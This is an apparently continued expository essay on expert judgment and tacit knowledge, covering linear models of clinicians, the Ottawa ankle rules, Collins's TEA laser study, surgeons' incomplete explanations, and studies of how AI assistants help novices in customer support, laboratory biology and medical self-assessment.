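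Here r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcome. The other symbols come from two weighted sums of the same cues. The first sum uses the weights that best predict the outcome. Its correlation with the outcome, Rₑ, measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues. The second sum uses the weights that best predict the judge's judgments. Its correlation with those judgments, Rₛ, measures how consistently the judge uses the cues. G is the correlation between the two sums, and measures how well the judge's weights match the ones that best predict the outcome.

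C is the correlation between the errors of the two weighted sums, the one that predicts the outcome and the one that predicts the judgments. A positive C suggests that the judge knows something useful that isn't on the list of cues, or combines the cues in a useful way that a weighted sum can't capture.

Suppose that a pathologist's weights are nearly right (G = 0.9), the cues predict survival fairly well (Rₑ = 0.7), the pathologist is fairly consistent (Rₛ = 0.8), and C is zero. Then

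r = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504

A formula that uses the pathologist's own weights can replace the pathologist's overall judgment. It always gives the same answer for the same cues, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The formula contains no information about survival that the pathologist lacks. It is more accurate only because it applies the weights consistently. A formula with the best weights would reach 0.7.

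### Models of judges

Researchers have found many times that a crude model of an expert can outperform the expert. Lewis Goldberg built models of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using the 11 scales of a personality test. Dawes reports that 26 of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) is the largest collection of such results, covering almost 320,000 judgments in 259 settings. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55. Models of the same judges would have averaged 0.64, although this figure is probably too high because it comes from the cases used to build the models. The judges' consistency averaged only 0.80. Expertise made no clear difference to accuracy, but experts and novices mostly worked on different tasks. After allowing for some of these differences, Karelaia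 and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at weighting the cues.

A model of a judge isn't always more accurate than the judge. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reports the gain for many individual studies, and for the three Hodgkin's pathologists it was −0.01. This makes sense, because the pathologists' overall ratings had almost no relation to survival, and a formula that copies their weights just applies the same poor weights more consistently. Einhorn's formulas worked because he derived the weights from the patients' survival times.

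In another study, Robert Libby had 43 bank loan officers predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right for 74 per cent of the firms, and statistical models of their judgments were right for 72 per cent. When Goldberg reanalysed the data after adjusting some very skewed financial ratios, 72 per cent of the models beat their officers, so the result depended on how the ratios were prepared. A formula fitted to actual bankruptcies was right 82 per cent of the time.

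### When a novice reads the cues

In the example with the pathologist, an expert still had to rate the slides. Suppose that a novice rates them instead, and the formula combines the novice's ratings in the same way. If the resulting totals have a correlation of 0.6 with the totals from the expert's ratings, the accuracy of the novice with the formula is

0.6 × 0.63 = 0.378

This is well below the 0.504 that the expert achieves without help. The formula removes the inconsistency in combining the cues, but the novice adds a larger error in reading them.

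The calculation assumes that once we know the expert's total for a slide, the difference between the novice's total and the expert's does not further help us predict how long the patient will live. This may be false. A novice who overlooks a feature mainly in the most advanced cases would do worse than 0.378, and one who notices something useful that the expert ignores would do better.

If the errors are independent, the novice with the formula outperforms the expert only when their totals correlate above 0.8. This threshold equals the expert's consistency, Rₛ, because everything else in the calculation cancels out. A novice therefore has the best chance when the cues are easy to read and experts combine them inconsistently. The psychology students who ticked abnormalities that weren't on the ECGs would have entered the wrong numbers into even a perfect formula.

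Karelaia and Hogarth found that people who have to combine cues in their heads also learn better when told how the cues relate to the outcome, but not when told only whether each judgment was right. An explanation can therefore pass on the weights quite well. The research on skin lesions and X-rays suggests that the ability to recognise the cues is harder to pass on.

### Nurses and the Ottawa rules

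Hospitals use simple rules that let less specialised staff make some decisions. The best known is probably the Ottawa ankle rules, which Ian Stiell and colleagues in Canada began to develop in 1992. Only about 15 per cent of people who come to hospital with an ankle injury have a significant fracture, but hospitals used to X-ray nearly all of them. According to *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*, the rules depend only on whether particular bones are tender and whether the patient can put weight on the foot.

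*Clinical Value of the Ottawa Ankle Rules for Diagnosis of Fractures* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2013) describes the rules' sensitivity, the share of fractures they detect, as nearly perfect. Whether this holds in practice depends partly on who applies them.

*Advanced paramedics and nurses can deliver safe and effective pre‐hospital and in‐hospital emergency care* describes an Australian study by Hui Lau and colleagues (2012) of 51 patients who saw nurse practitioners and 123 who saw emergency doctors. The nurse practitioners judged that 78 per cent of their patients needed an X-ray, and the doctors 89 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The nurse practitioners missed no fractures, while one group of doctors, the medical registrars, missed 28.6 per cent. That percentage and the reported significance test are both consistent with two missed fractures among only seven patients.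 The nurse practitioners' record is also limited evidence of accuracy, because only about nine of their patients had a fracture, and someone who misses one fracture in four would still find all nine about 8 per cent of the time.

An audit at a large hospital in South Australia, *Adequacy of clinical information in X-ray referrals for traumatic ankle injury*, found lower accuracy. Physiotherapists did best, with a sensitivity of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for consultants, the most senior doctors. If 150 of every 1,000 patients have a fracture, a sensitivity of 0.86 means missing 21 of those fractures. Consultants had referred only 13 of the patients in the audit, and these may have been more complicated cases. The audit also relied on referral forms, so some apparent mistakes may have been poor note-taking.

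*Validation of the Ottawa knee rule in adults* gives more detail about a similar rule for knees. The table shows how often the rule detected a fracture when members of each profession used it, and how often it called for an X-ray when there was no fracture.

| Who applied the rule | Patients | Fractures detected | X-ray advised without a fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapists | 26 | 5 of 5 | 14 of 21 |
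| Nurses | 20 | 2 of 2 | 12 of 18 |
| Resident doctors | 95 | 8 of 13 | 41 of 82 |
| Consultants | 8 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The doctors missed seven fractures and the other staff missed none. If profession made no difference, all seven misses would fall to the doctors about 6 per cent of the time, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence. The nurses and physiotherapists also advised an X-ray for 72 per cent of their patients, compared with 50 per cent for the doctors, and anyone who calls for more X-rays will find more fractures. But the nurses and physiotherapists would have sent two thirds of the patients without a fracture for an unnecessary X-ray. The consultants would have done this for one of only four patients, which is too few for a meaningful comparison.

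Nurses can apply these rules reasonably well because the cues are easy to read. They have to know where to press, but the patient tells them whether it hurts. The features in the ABCD rule for moles are much harder for a beginner to judge. The Ottawa rules also have a limited purpose, which is to exclude fractures so that some patients can avoid an X-ray (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022, *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*). They don't let a nurse do the work of an orthopaedic surgeon. A false alarm leads to an X-ray, which will show that nothing is broken.

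### What experts contribute

Experts usually choose the cues that go into a formula. In Einhorn's study, the pathologists picked the nine features that he combined. Dawes argues that experts' special skill is knowing what to look for and whether it is a good or bad sign. The exact weights often matter much less. When Dawes gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of students' colleges, the total correlated 0.48 with professors' later ratings of the students. The correlation for the admissions committee's ratings was only 0.19, although he could compare the two for just 23 students.

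Equal weights work only if each cue is counted in the right direction, which isn't always obvious. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care units who could detect serious infections before blood tests did. Interviewers eventually identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a formula based on adult medicine would have counted them as evidence against infection.

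Experts may also know a decisive fact that is too rare to be in the formula. If a patient with a promising biopsy has just had a massive heart attack, any doctor would disregard a formula that predicts ten more years of life. Doctors who have examined a patient may know many such facts. Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which a specialist who had examined intensive care patients made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II. A later version outperformed doctors' judgments, so improving the formula may remove at least some of the experts' advantage.

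In the lens model, this kind of knowledge appears in C. The pathologist in the example would need a C of about 0.29 to match the formula's accuracy of 0.63. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.17 in studies of experts, which would raise the pathologist's accuracy from 0.504 to about 0.58. By this estimate, the expert's extra knowledge helps but doesn't quite make up for inconsistency.

If experts can see the formula's answer and overrule it, they tend to make too many exceptions. Hal Arkes and colleagues asked people to choose between two candidates for a baseball award, and told them that picking the player whose team had finished higher would be right 70 per cent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew less, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following it. Dawes and colleagues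 cite a similar result for clinicians diagnosing psychosis, but they acknowledge that researchers have tested this in only a few fields.

Conditions can also change after a formula is built. Hodgkin's disease was once untreatable, so a formula based on patients from that time would be far too pessimistic about patients who can get effective treatment. It would keep making the same predictions until someone who understood the disease replaced it. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend a formula only when it is worth the cost, conditions are unlikely to change much, and there are enough similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome and a trustworthy list of variables. They also want people to keep supervising it.

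### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied how people such as fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the situation offers cues with a stable relation to what happens next, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

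A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and a commander who misreads the signs soon finds out. Someone who picks stocks has no such cues to learn, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Experience can even make intuition worse if the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he was infecting the patients himself.

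These conditions may explain the Hodgkin's result. Pathologists can check with a colleague straight away whether a slide contains nodules, but may not learn for years, or ever, how long the patient lived. They would have had a much better chance to learn to read the features than to learn what the features meant for survival.

Formulas outperform experts most clearly when the cues are weak, because formulas use them consistently. They also do better in highly predictable situations, where people fail mainly through lapses of attention. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical predictions were better than the experts' in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in eight. In more than half of the studies, then, the experts did about as well as the formulas or better.

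An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, since people can feel sure of an intuition without knowing where it came from. A novice would do better to ask how predictable the outcome is and how often the expert has found out whether similar judgments were correct. The answers can differ between tasks in the same job. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what a company is owed but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that neither professionals nor observers can easily tell where such skill ends.

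## Skill that experts cannot put into words

A formula can combine cues only after someone has named them, and experts can't always name the cues they use. The neonatal nurses who spotted infections early needed interviewers' help to identify the signs they were using, and chick sexers often can't say how they tell males from females. Both groups have tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people use but have not stated or can't fully state.

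As the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) notes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have such knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi put it as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve keeps the bicycle up. The curve that just balances the lean has the radius

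r = v²/(g · tan θ)

where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the angle of lean. At five metres per second and a lean of five degrees, r is about 29 metres. At half the speed it is about seven. Few cyclists know this formula, and a beginner who learned it would still fall off, because nobody can measure the angle and work out the curve in time.

Correct descriptions don't always help novices perform a skill, but in chick sexing a short description helped them do what professionals couldn't explain. An expert's inability to explain a skill therefore doesn't prove that it can't be put into words.

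### Four reasons why knowledge goes unsaid

An experienced driver teaching a friend to drive a car with a clutch may forget to tell him to press the clutch before the car stops. She knows this and would say so if he asked, but it doesn't occur to her that anyone might not know it.

When someone asks an experienced driver how she decides when to change gear, she may say that she listens to the engine. That sounds plausible, but she is partly guessing, because she has changed gear so often that she no longer notices herself deciding. Ericsson and Simon described this gap in what people can report when they think aloud.

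An experienced driver notices how far she lifts the clutch before the car begins to move, but telling a learner "about halfway" doesn't help him. She can let him lift it slowly and tell him "there" when the engine note drops. Sometimes an expert's movements are also a better guide than her description of them. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) gives the example of a tennis teacher, whose pupils may learn more accurately how she serves by watching her than by listening to her analysis.

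A learner may ask an experienced driver when it is all right to pull out in front of another car. The answer depends on what other drivers in the city expect, and it changes as their expectations change. The experienced driver learned it by driving among them, and the learner will have to do the same.

Collins thinks that even algebra depends on knowledge of this last kind. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he points out that a pupil who can solve equations also knows that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, but can stand for unrelated things in different equations. A teacher can say which week she taught the class to solve equations, but not when she taught them to use symbols. Gerace's students who didn't recognise the 2 in sin²x as a power had learned the rule about powers without this background knowledge of how symbols are used.

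In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguished knowledge that people could state but haven't, knowledge in the body, and collective knowledge. According to Taber's (2013) review, Collins locates collective knowledge in society rather than in any one person, and individuals have it only by taking part in that society. If that is right, even a more thorough interview with one expert won't capture all of it, because the expert depends on other people to keep it up to date.

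Experts leave things out of explanations for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy. If the expert forgot to mention the clutch, the novice only has to ask. If the expert makes a decision automatically, an interviewer may have to take them through particular cases. To learn the feel of the pedal, the novice needs a demonstration and some practice. It is often hard to tell which reason applies, because in every case the novice notices only that something is missing.

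### Seven laboratories and a laser

Collins looked for tacit knowledge among physicists who were building a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. It worked at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of the even discharge the laser requires. The Canadians solved this by using a pulse too short for an arc to form. The equipment was cheap by the standards of physics, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

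In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory that already had one, telephoned it, or taken on someone who had worked there. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed, and the builders had to go back or call again.

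In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. A circuit diagram shows a line from a capacitor, which stores the electricity for the pulse, to the laser's upper electrode. The capacitor is heavy, so anyone working from the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench and connect it with a long lead. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode and keep the lead short.

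The length matters because a longer wire has more inductance, meaning that it resists a sudden change in current more strongly. In a simple circuit, the time the current takes to reach its peak is about

t = (π/2) · √(L · C)

where L is the inductance and C the capacitance. If most of the inductance is in the lead, making the lead four times as long roughly doubles t, which may give an arc time to form. The diagram is correct, but it has no way of showing that this particular line must be short.

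A visitor could copy the laser's frame without understanding it, and the people who had built it often didn't understand it either. One Canadian physicist realised from experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone then thought unimportant. Another physicist told Collins that he had four theories of how his laser worked and that they contradicted each other.

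Explanations could also include too much. One laboratory sent out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found such electrodes impossible to make. Another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that the first British group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the second.

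The scientists didn't talk, partly because their universities saw each other as rivals. They let visitors in and answered their questions, but some avoided volunteering anything. One said that he always told the truth, but "not the whole truth". Many of the early articles were also written mainly to establish who had been first. So some of what the documents lacked was simply secret, and we can't tell from Collins's interviews how much.

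The story is good evidence that written accounts of a new technique leave out things that matter, but weaker evidence for Collins's larger claim that all knowledge includes rules that may be impossible to formulate, because once people know that a short lead matters, they can say so in one sentence. By the time Collins published his study, a much more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory that wanted to follow it still telephoned its authors first to check that the measurements were correct.

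Other techniques have taken far longer to spread. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire (how slowly its vibrations die away) about 20 years before anyone in the West managed to repeat their results in 1999. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge of how to make the measurement.

### How much surgeons leave out

Richard Clark, an educational psychologist, and David Feldon often say that experts may leave out about 70 per cent of a procedure when they explain it. Clark and his colleagues have studied how much experts mention of routine procedures, such as those surgeons teach. These should be easier to explain than the work of physicists inventing a laser, who can't explain what they haven't yet discovered.

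Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons performing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Each was teaching a junior doctor who had little experience of the procedure and only watched. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud, describing every step and decision as thoroughly as they could. Afterwards, in structured interviews, the surgeons helped produce a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions. The table shows how much of this list each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

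| Surgeon | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues studied three surgeons whose department considered them outstanding teachers. The surgeons knew that they were being studied. The researchers conclude that the surgeons' skill had become automatic, so the surgeons had lost access to parts of it.

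That may be true of some steps, but other omissions have simpler explanations. The list includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking the equipment, which a surgeon might not discuss once the examination has begun. It also includes removing polyps, which not every patient has. Each surgeon taught only one case, so a step that didn't arise would count as an omission. The surgeons had a second chance to describe the whole procedure afterwards, which reduces this problem, but the percentages in the table come from the teaching session.

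*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared how three experts taught an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway with a 46-item list drawn up with the help of three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 60 per cent of the list: 10 of the 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time.

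Both studies suggest that experts who demonstrate a procedure with commentary leave out about half of the steps and most of the decisions. Each study had only three experts, so the exact percentages mean little. An expert who does a step differently from the surgeons behind the list would also seem to have left it out.

### What an interviewer can recover

The structured interviews in these studies are a form of cognitive task analysis. The interviewer goes through a task with an expert and asks at each point what the expert noticed, what the alternatives were and how the expert chose between them. In the 2014 study, experts who described the procedure without prompting covered 20 of the 46 items on average, and prompting raised the average to 31.

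The experts could put the 11 extra items into words when someone asked. Either they had not thought to mention these items before, or the questions helped them reconstruct what they did automatically. The 15 items still missing may include skills they couldn't describe, as well as steps they performed differently or didn't regard as steps.

Interviewing several experts should fill some of the gaps. If each covers two thirds of the items, and they omit items independently, the share that at least one of three experts mentions is

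1 − (1/3)³ ≈ 0.96

In practice it would probably be lower, because experts are likely to have automated the same parts of a task.

Someone can also know which decisions a procedure requires without being able to make them. One of the 16 decisions listed for a colonoscopy is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A junior doctor can usefully learn from the list that there is a limit and that it is important, but not what too much resistance feels like.

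Even so, training based on these interviews seems to work well. A 2013 meta-analysis by Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon found an average benefit of about 0.87 standard deviations over other training, which would put the average trainee ahead of about 81 per cent of the comparison group.

The interviews may not account for all of the learners' improvement. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that the new courses in earlier studies contained knowledge from the interviews, but their designers had often also changed how it was taught, so learners might have benefited from better lessons with any content. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give both groups equally well-designed lessons and base only one group's lessons on the interviews.

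Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on their analysis of a colonoscopy, and they cite an estimate that such analysis takes 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise. A hospital can justify that much time for a procedure it teaches every year, but someone who needs an expert's advice about one unusual problem can't.

### What novices get from an expert's explanation

Experts who leave out steps may also fail to notice that a novice is lost. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds tested how well people with different amounts of experience predict novices' performance. According to the training company OpenSesame, one of the tasks was to save and erase voicemail messages on a mobile phone, at a time when many people had never used one. The more expert people were, the more they underestimated how long a beginner would need. Hinds tried several ways of correcting this, but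 the experts resisted them. People with an intermediate level of skill made better predictions.

Knowing simple facts produces a similar bias. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, people studied the answers to trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know them. Their own knowledge consistently affected their estimates. Someone who has just learned a country's capital can at least remember not knowing it, but a physicist may not remember a time when a falling block and a compressed spring didn't suggest conservation of energy.

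Novices can still benefit from learning from experts. Hinds, Michael Patterson and Jeffrey Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by Abstraction*, had experts and beginners explain to novices how to wire an electronic circuit. The experts used more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. Novices who had learned from beginners were better at wiring that same circuit, but those who had learned from experts were better at wiring a different one.

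A beginner might tell a novice to connect the red wire to the third terminal. That is what the novice needs for that circuit, but it doesn't help with the next one. An expert might explain that current needs a complete path from one side of the battery to the other. The novice then has to work out where each wire goes, and makes more mistakes, but can use the same idea on other circuits.

Andreas Lachner and Matthias Nückles have studied why experts' explanations help with new problems. Their experiments used explanations of bacterial endocarditis written by medical students and cardiologists. Schmidt and Boshuizen also used this heart infection. In an earlier experiment, Lachner and Nückles found that novices who read a cardiologist's explanation were better at applying it to other problems. This was because the cardiologists connected their ideas, whereas students' explanations tended to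 break up into fragments. The cardiologists also left out more detail, but this didn't account for the advantage.

In *Experts’ Explanations Engage Novices in Deep-Processing*, Lachner and Nückles (2013) asked 68 university students, mostly first-years in medicine or biology, to think aloud as they read one of four explanations. Two were by cardiologists with at least 15 years of experience and two by fifth-year medical students. Afterwards the readers took a test of facts about endocarditis and answered two harder questions, such as whether it could cause a stroke.

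| | Cardiologist's explanation | Medical student's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (out of 9) | 4.76 | 4.18 |
| Harder questions (out of 9) | 5.44 | 3.63 |
| Share of comments that restated the text | 33% | 51% |
| Share that connected it with prior knowledge | 20% | 11% |

The difference in facts could have been due to chance. The difference on the harder questions was about one standard deviation, which is very large for a text of roughly 150 words. Readers of the cardiologists' explanations also did more of the self-explaining that Chi, Bassok and colleagues observed in students who learned well from worked examples.

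But Lachner and Nückles chose the two most coherent explanations by cardiologists and the two most fragmented ones by students. Their experiment therefore shows how much a coherent explanation can help, but it probably exaggerates the difference between a typical cardiologist and a typical student. A medical expert also wrote the model answers for the harder questions, which may have favoured readers who had picked up an expert's phrasing.

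These results are compatible with the surgeons' omissions. Someone carrying out a procedure needs every step, and a missing one may stop them completely. Understanding why an infected heart valve can cause a stroke takes a few ideas and the connections between them, so an expert who skips the details may make the explanation easier to follow. The cardiologists also had time to write, while a surgeon steering a camera through someone's bowel has much less attention to spare. And the cardiologists were describing how a disease works, which they had once learned in words.

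### An assistant trained on conversations

If experts can't say what they do, one alternative is to record them at work and have a machine look for patterns. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied such a case in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A company that sells business software gave an AI assistant to its customer-support agents, who answer questions by text chat. The developer had trained the assistant on past conversations, using data on their outcomes and on which agents performed best. During a chat, it suggested replies and relevant technical documents, which the agent could use, change or ignore.

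The company introduced the assistant gradually, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. In their data on more than 5,000 agents, those with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The gains were much larger for new and less skilled agents, about 34 per cent in the 2023 version of the study. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

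The less skilled agents also began to write more like the skilled ones, as *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) notes in its summary of the early version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant picked up some of the best agents' tacit knowledge and passed it on. Those agents did not have to explain anything, because the records showed when they apologised and when they asked another question, though they might not have been able to say how they chose.

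The assistant sometimes failed, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues see how agents worked without it. Agents who had been using it still handled chats faster during an outage than they had before they got it, so they had learned from it as well as relied on it. The effect was small in outages soon after they started using it and grew with longer use.

This is impressive evidence against the idea that tacit skill can spread only through long apprenticeship. Agents improve with experience anyway, but the study controlled for time in the job. However, it mainly measured speed during outages, and the agents were still handling questions about the same products. It doesn't show how they would have done with a kind of problem that was new to both them and the assistant.

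*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomised experiment on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba, where an AI assistant suggested diagnoses and solutions to agents. Customers' ratings improved most for agents who had started with the lowest ratings. Those who had started with the highest got worse ratings with the assistant, and their customers were more likely to return with the same problem. The assistant evidently lacked something that these top agents already had. Because agents could decide when to use the suggestions, the experiment doesn't show whether the best agents followed poor advice or were just distracted by it.

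### Novices in the laboratory

AI help made much less difference in a trial of practical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory working on a series of biology tasks without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

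So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Suppose that a job has three parts, and that a novice has a 40 per cent chance of completing each. If the chances are independent, the probability of completing all three is

0.4³ = 0.064

Help that raised each chance to 50 per cent would nearly double this, to 0.125. With groups of this size, about five people would finish in one group and ten in the other, a difference that would usually not be statistically significant.

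The AI group tended to get further through the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest that a very large benefit is unlikely but a moderate one is quite possible. The trial used models from mid-2025, and those available at the end of 2026 are considerably more capable.

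Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This would make sense if some of what they lacked was easier to show than to say, although they may have liked the videos for other reasons.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy in answering biology questions and solving computing problems on a screen from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The subject matter therefore can't fully explain the poor result in the laboratory. The two studies used different tasks and different people, but one obvious difference is that a good answer from the model completed an on-screen task, whereas in the laboratory the novice still had to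 carry it out by hand.

The same is true of customer support. Agents work by writing replies, so they can send a good suggestion from the assistant almost unchanged. The record of the best agents' skill was also nearly complete, because customers saw only what those agents typed. Written records of laboratory work are more like the articles about the TEA laser. They describe what someone did but may omit how it looked or felt, and a model trained on them would have trouble supplying what is missing.

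The support agents also started with more knowledge than the laboratory novices. Even the new agents had been hired and trained for the job, and could usually tell whether a suggested reply made sense. Most of the novices had little experience to check instructions against, and the models sometimes gave them wrong details.

Feedback probably mattered too. A support agent learns from the customer's next message whether a reply has worked, and deals with many customers in a week. In the laboratory, a mistake might cause a visible failure only several days later, after the novice had done a dozen other things that could also have caused the failure.

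## Judging an answer with the help of an AI model

The novices in the laboratory trial eventually found out whether their instructions had worked, but someone who asks an AI model about a bad headache may have to act before knowing whether the reply is right. To use the model well, that person has to describe the headache, understand the reply and decide whether to accept it. A poor representation of the problem can lead to mistakes at each step, and a more knowledgeable model prevents only some of them.

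### What people leave out

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Some participants could consult one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

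The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Where the relevant condition appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Answer of a model that had the whole scenario | 91 to 99% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 66 to 73% |
| Final answer of a participant with a model | under 35% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models, so if a third of the people with models named one, about 47 per cent of the control group did. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and most people in both chose wrongly.

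The fall from the first row of the table to the second suggests that the models didn't receive all the information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

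Two other participants had a scenario about bleeding around the brain, which can kill within hours. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That person got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A model can reply differently even to identical messages, so the missing detail may not explain the different advice, but a doctor would want to know that the headache came on suddenly.

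The scenario also mentioned that the patient was at the cinema with friends on a Friday night. A physician with an illness script for this kind of bleeding knows that "suddenly" matters and "at the cinema" doesn't, but to someone without the script, both are just parts of the story. Some participants narrowed the conversation further by asking questions like "Could this be related to stress?", which give the model a category the novice has already chosen.

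Doctors ask questions to get the details that patients leave out, and a model could do the same. The models in the study date from 2024, and a newer one that asked how quickly the headache had started would recover much of the missing information. But developers would have to test this with people rather than simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient and told it to behave as if it had no medical knowledge, it named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of cases, far more often than the human participants. Despite its instructions, it may have been better at picking out the details that mattered.

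Participants lost even more between the model's replies and their own final answers. The replies contained 2.21 possible conditions on average, 34 per cent of them correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, 39 per cent of them correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. Part of the loss comes from the scoring, because an answer needed only one correct condition to count and a shorter list is less likely to include one.

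The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so some may not have tried very hard. A real patient would care more and could say where it hurt. But doctors had already put the participants' symptoms into words, while a real patient has to notice a stiff neck before deciding whether to mention it.

### Feeling that one has understood

Choosing between two suggested illnesses takes some understanding of both, and people tend to overestimate how much they understand. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with everyday objects. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. They explained in writing, step by step, how four of them worked, tried to answer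 a question that depended on the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone may feel sure they know how a zip works because they can picture the slider and the teeth, and discover only when writing it down that they can't say how the slider locks the teeth together.

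People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the modesty that any difficult test might produce can't fully explain the result. A person who has forgotten a capital usually notices at once, but people assume that understanding one level of a mechanism brings understanding of the level below, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they may also mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works.

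This is true of educated people too. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and says scientists may not be so different. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that AI will make the illusion worse, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up.

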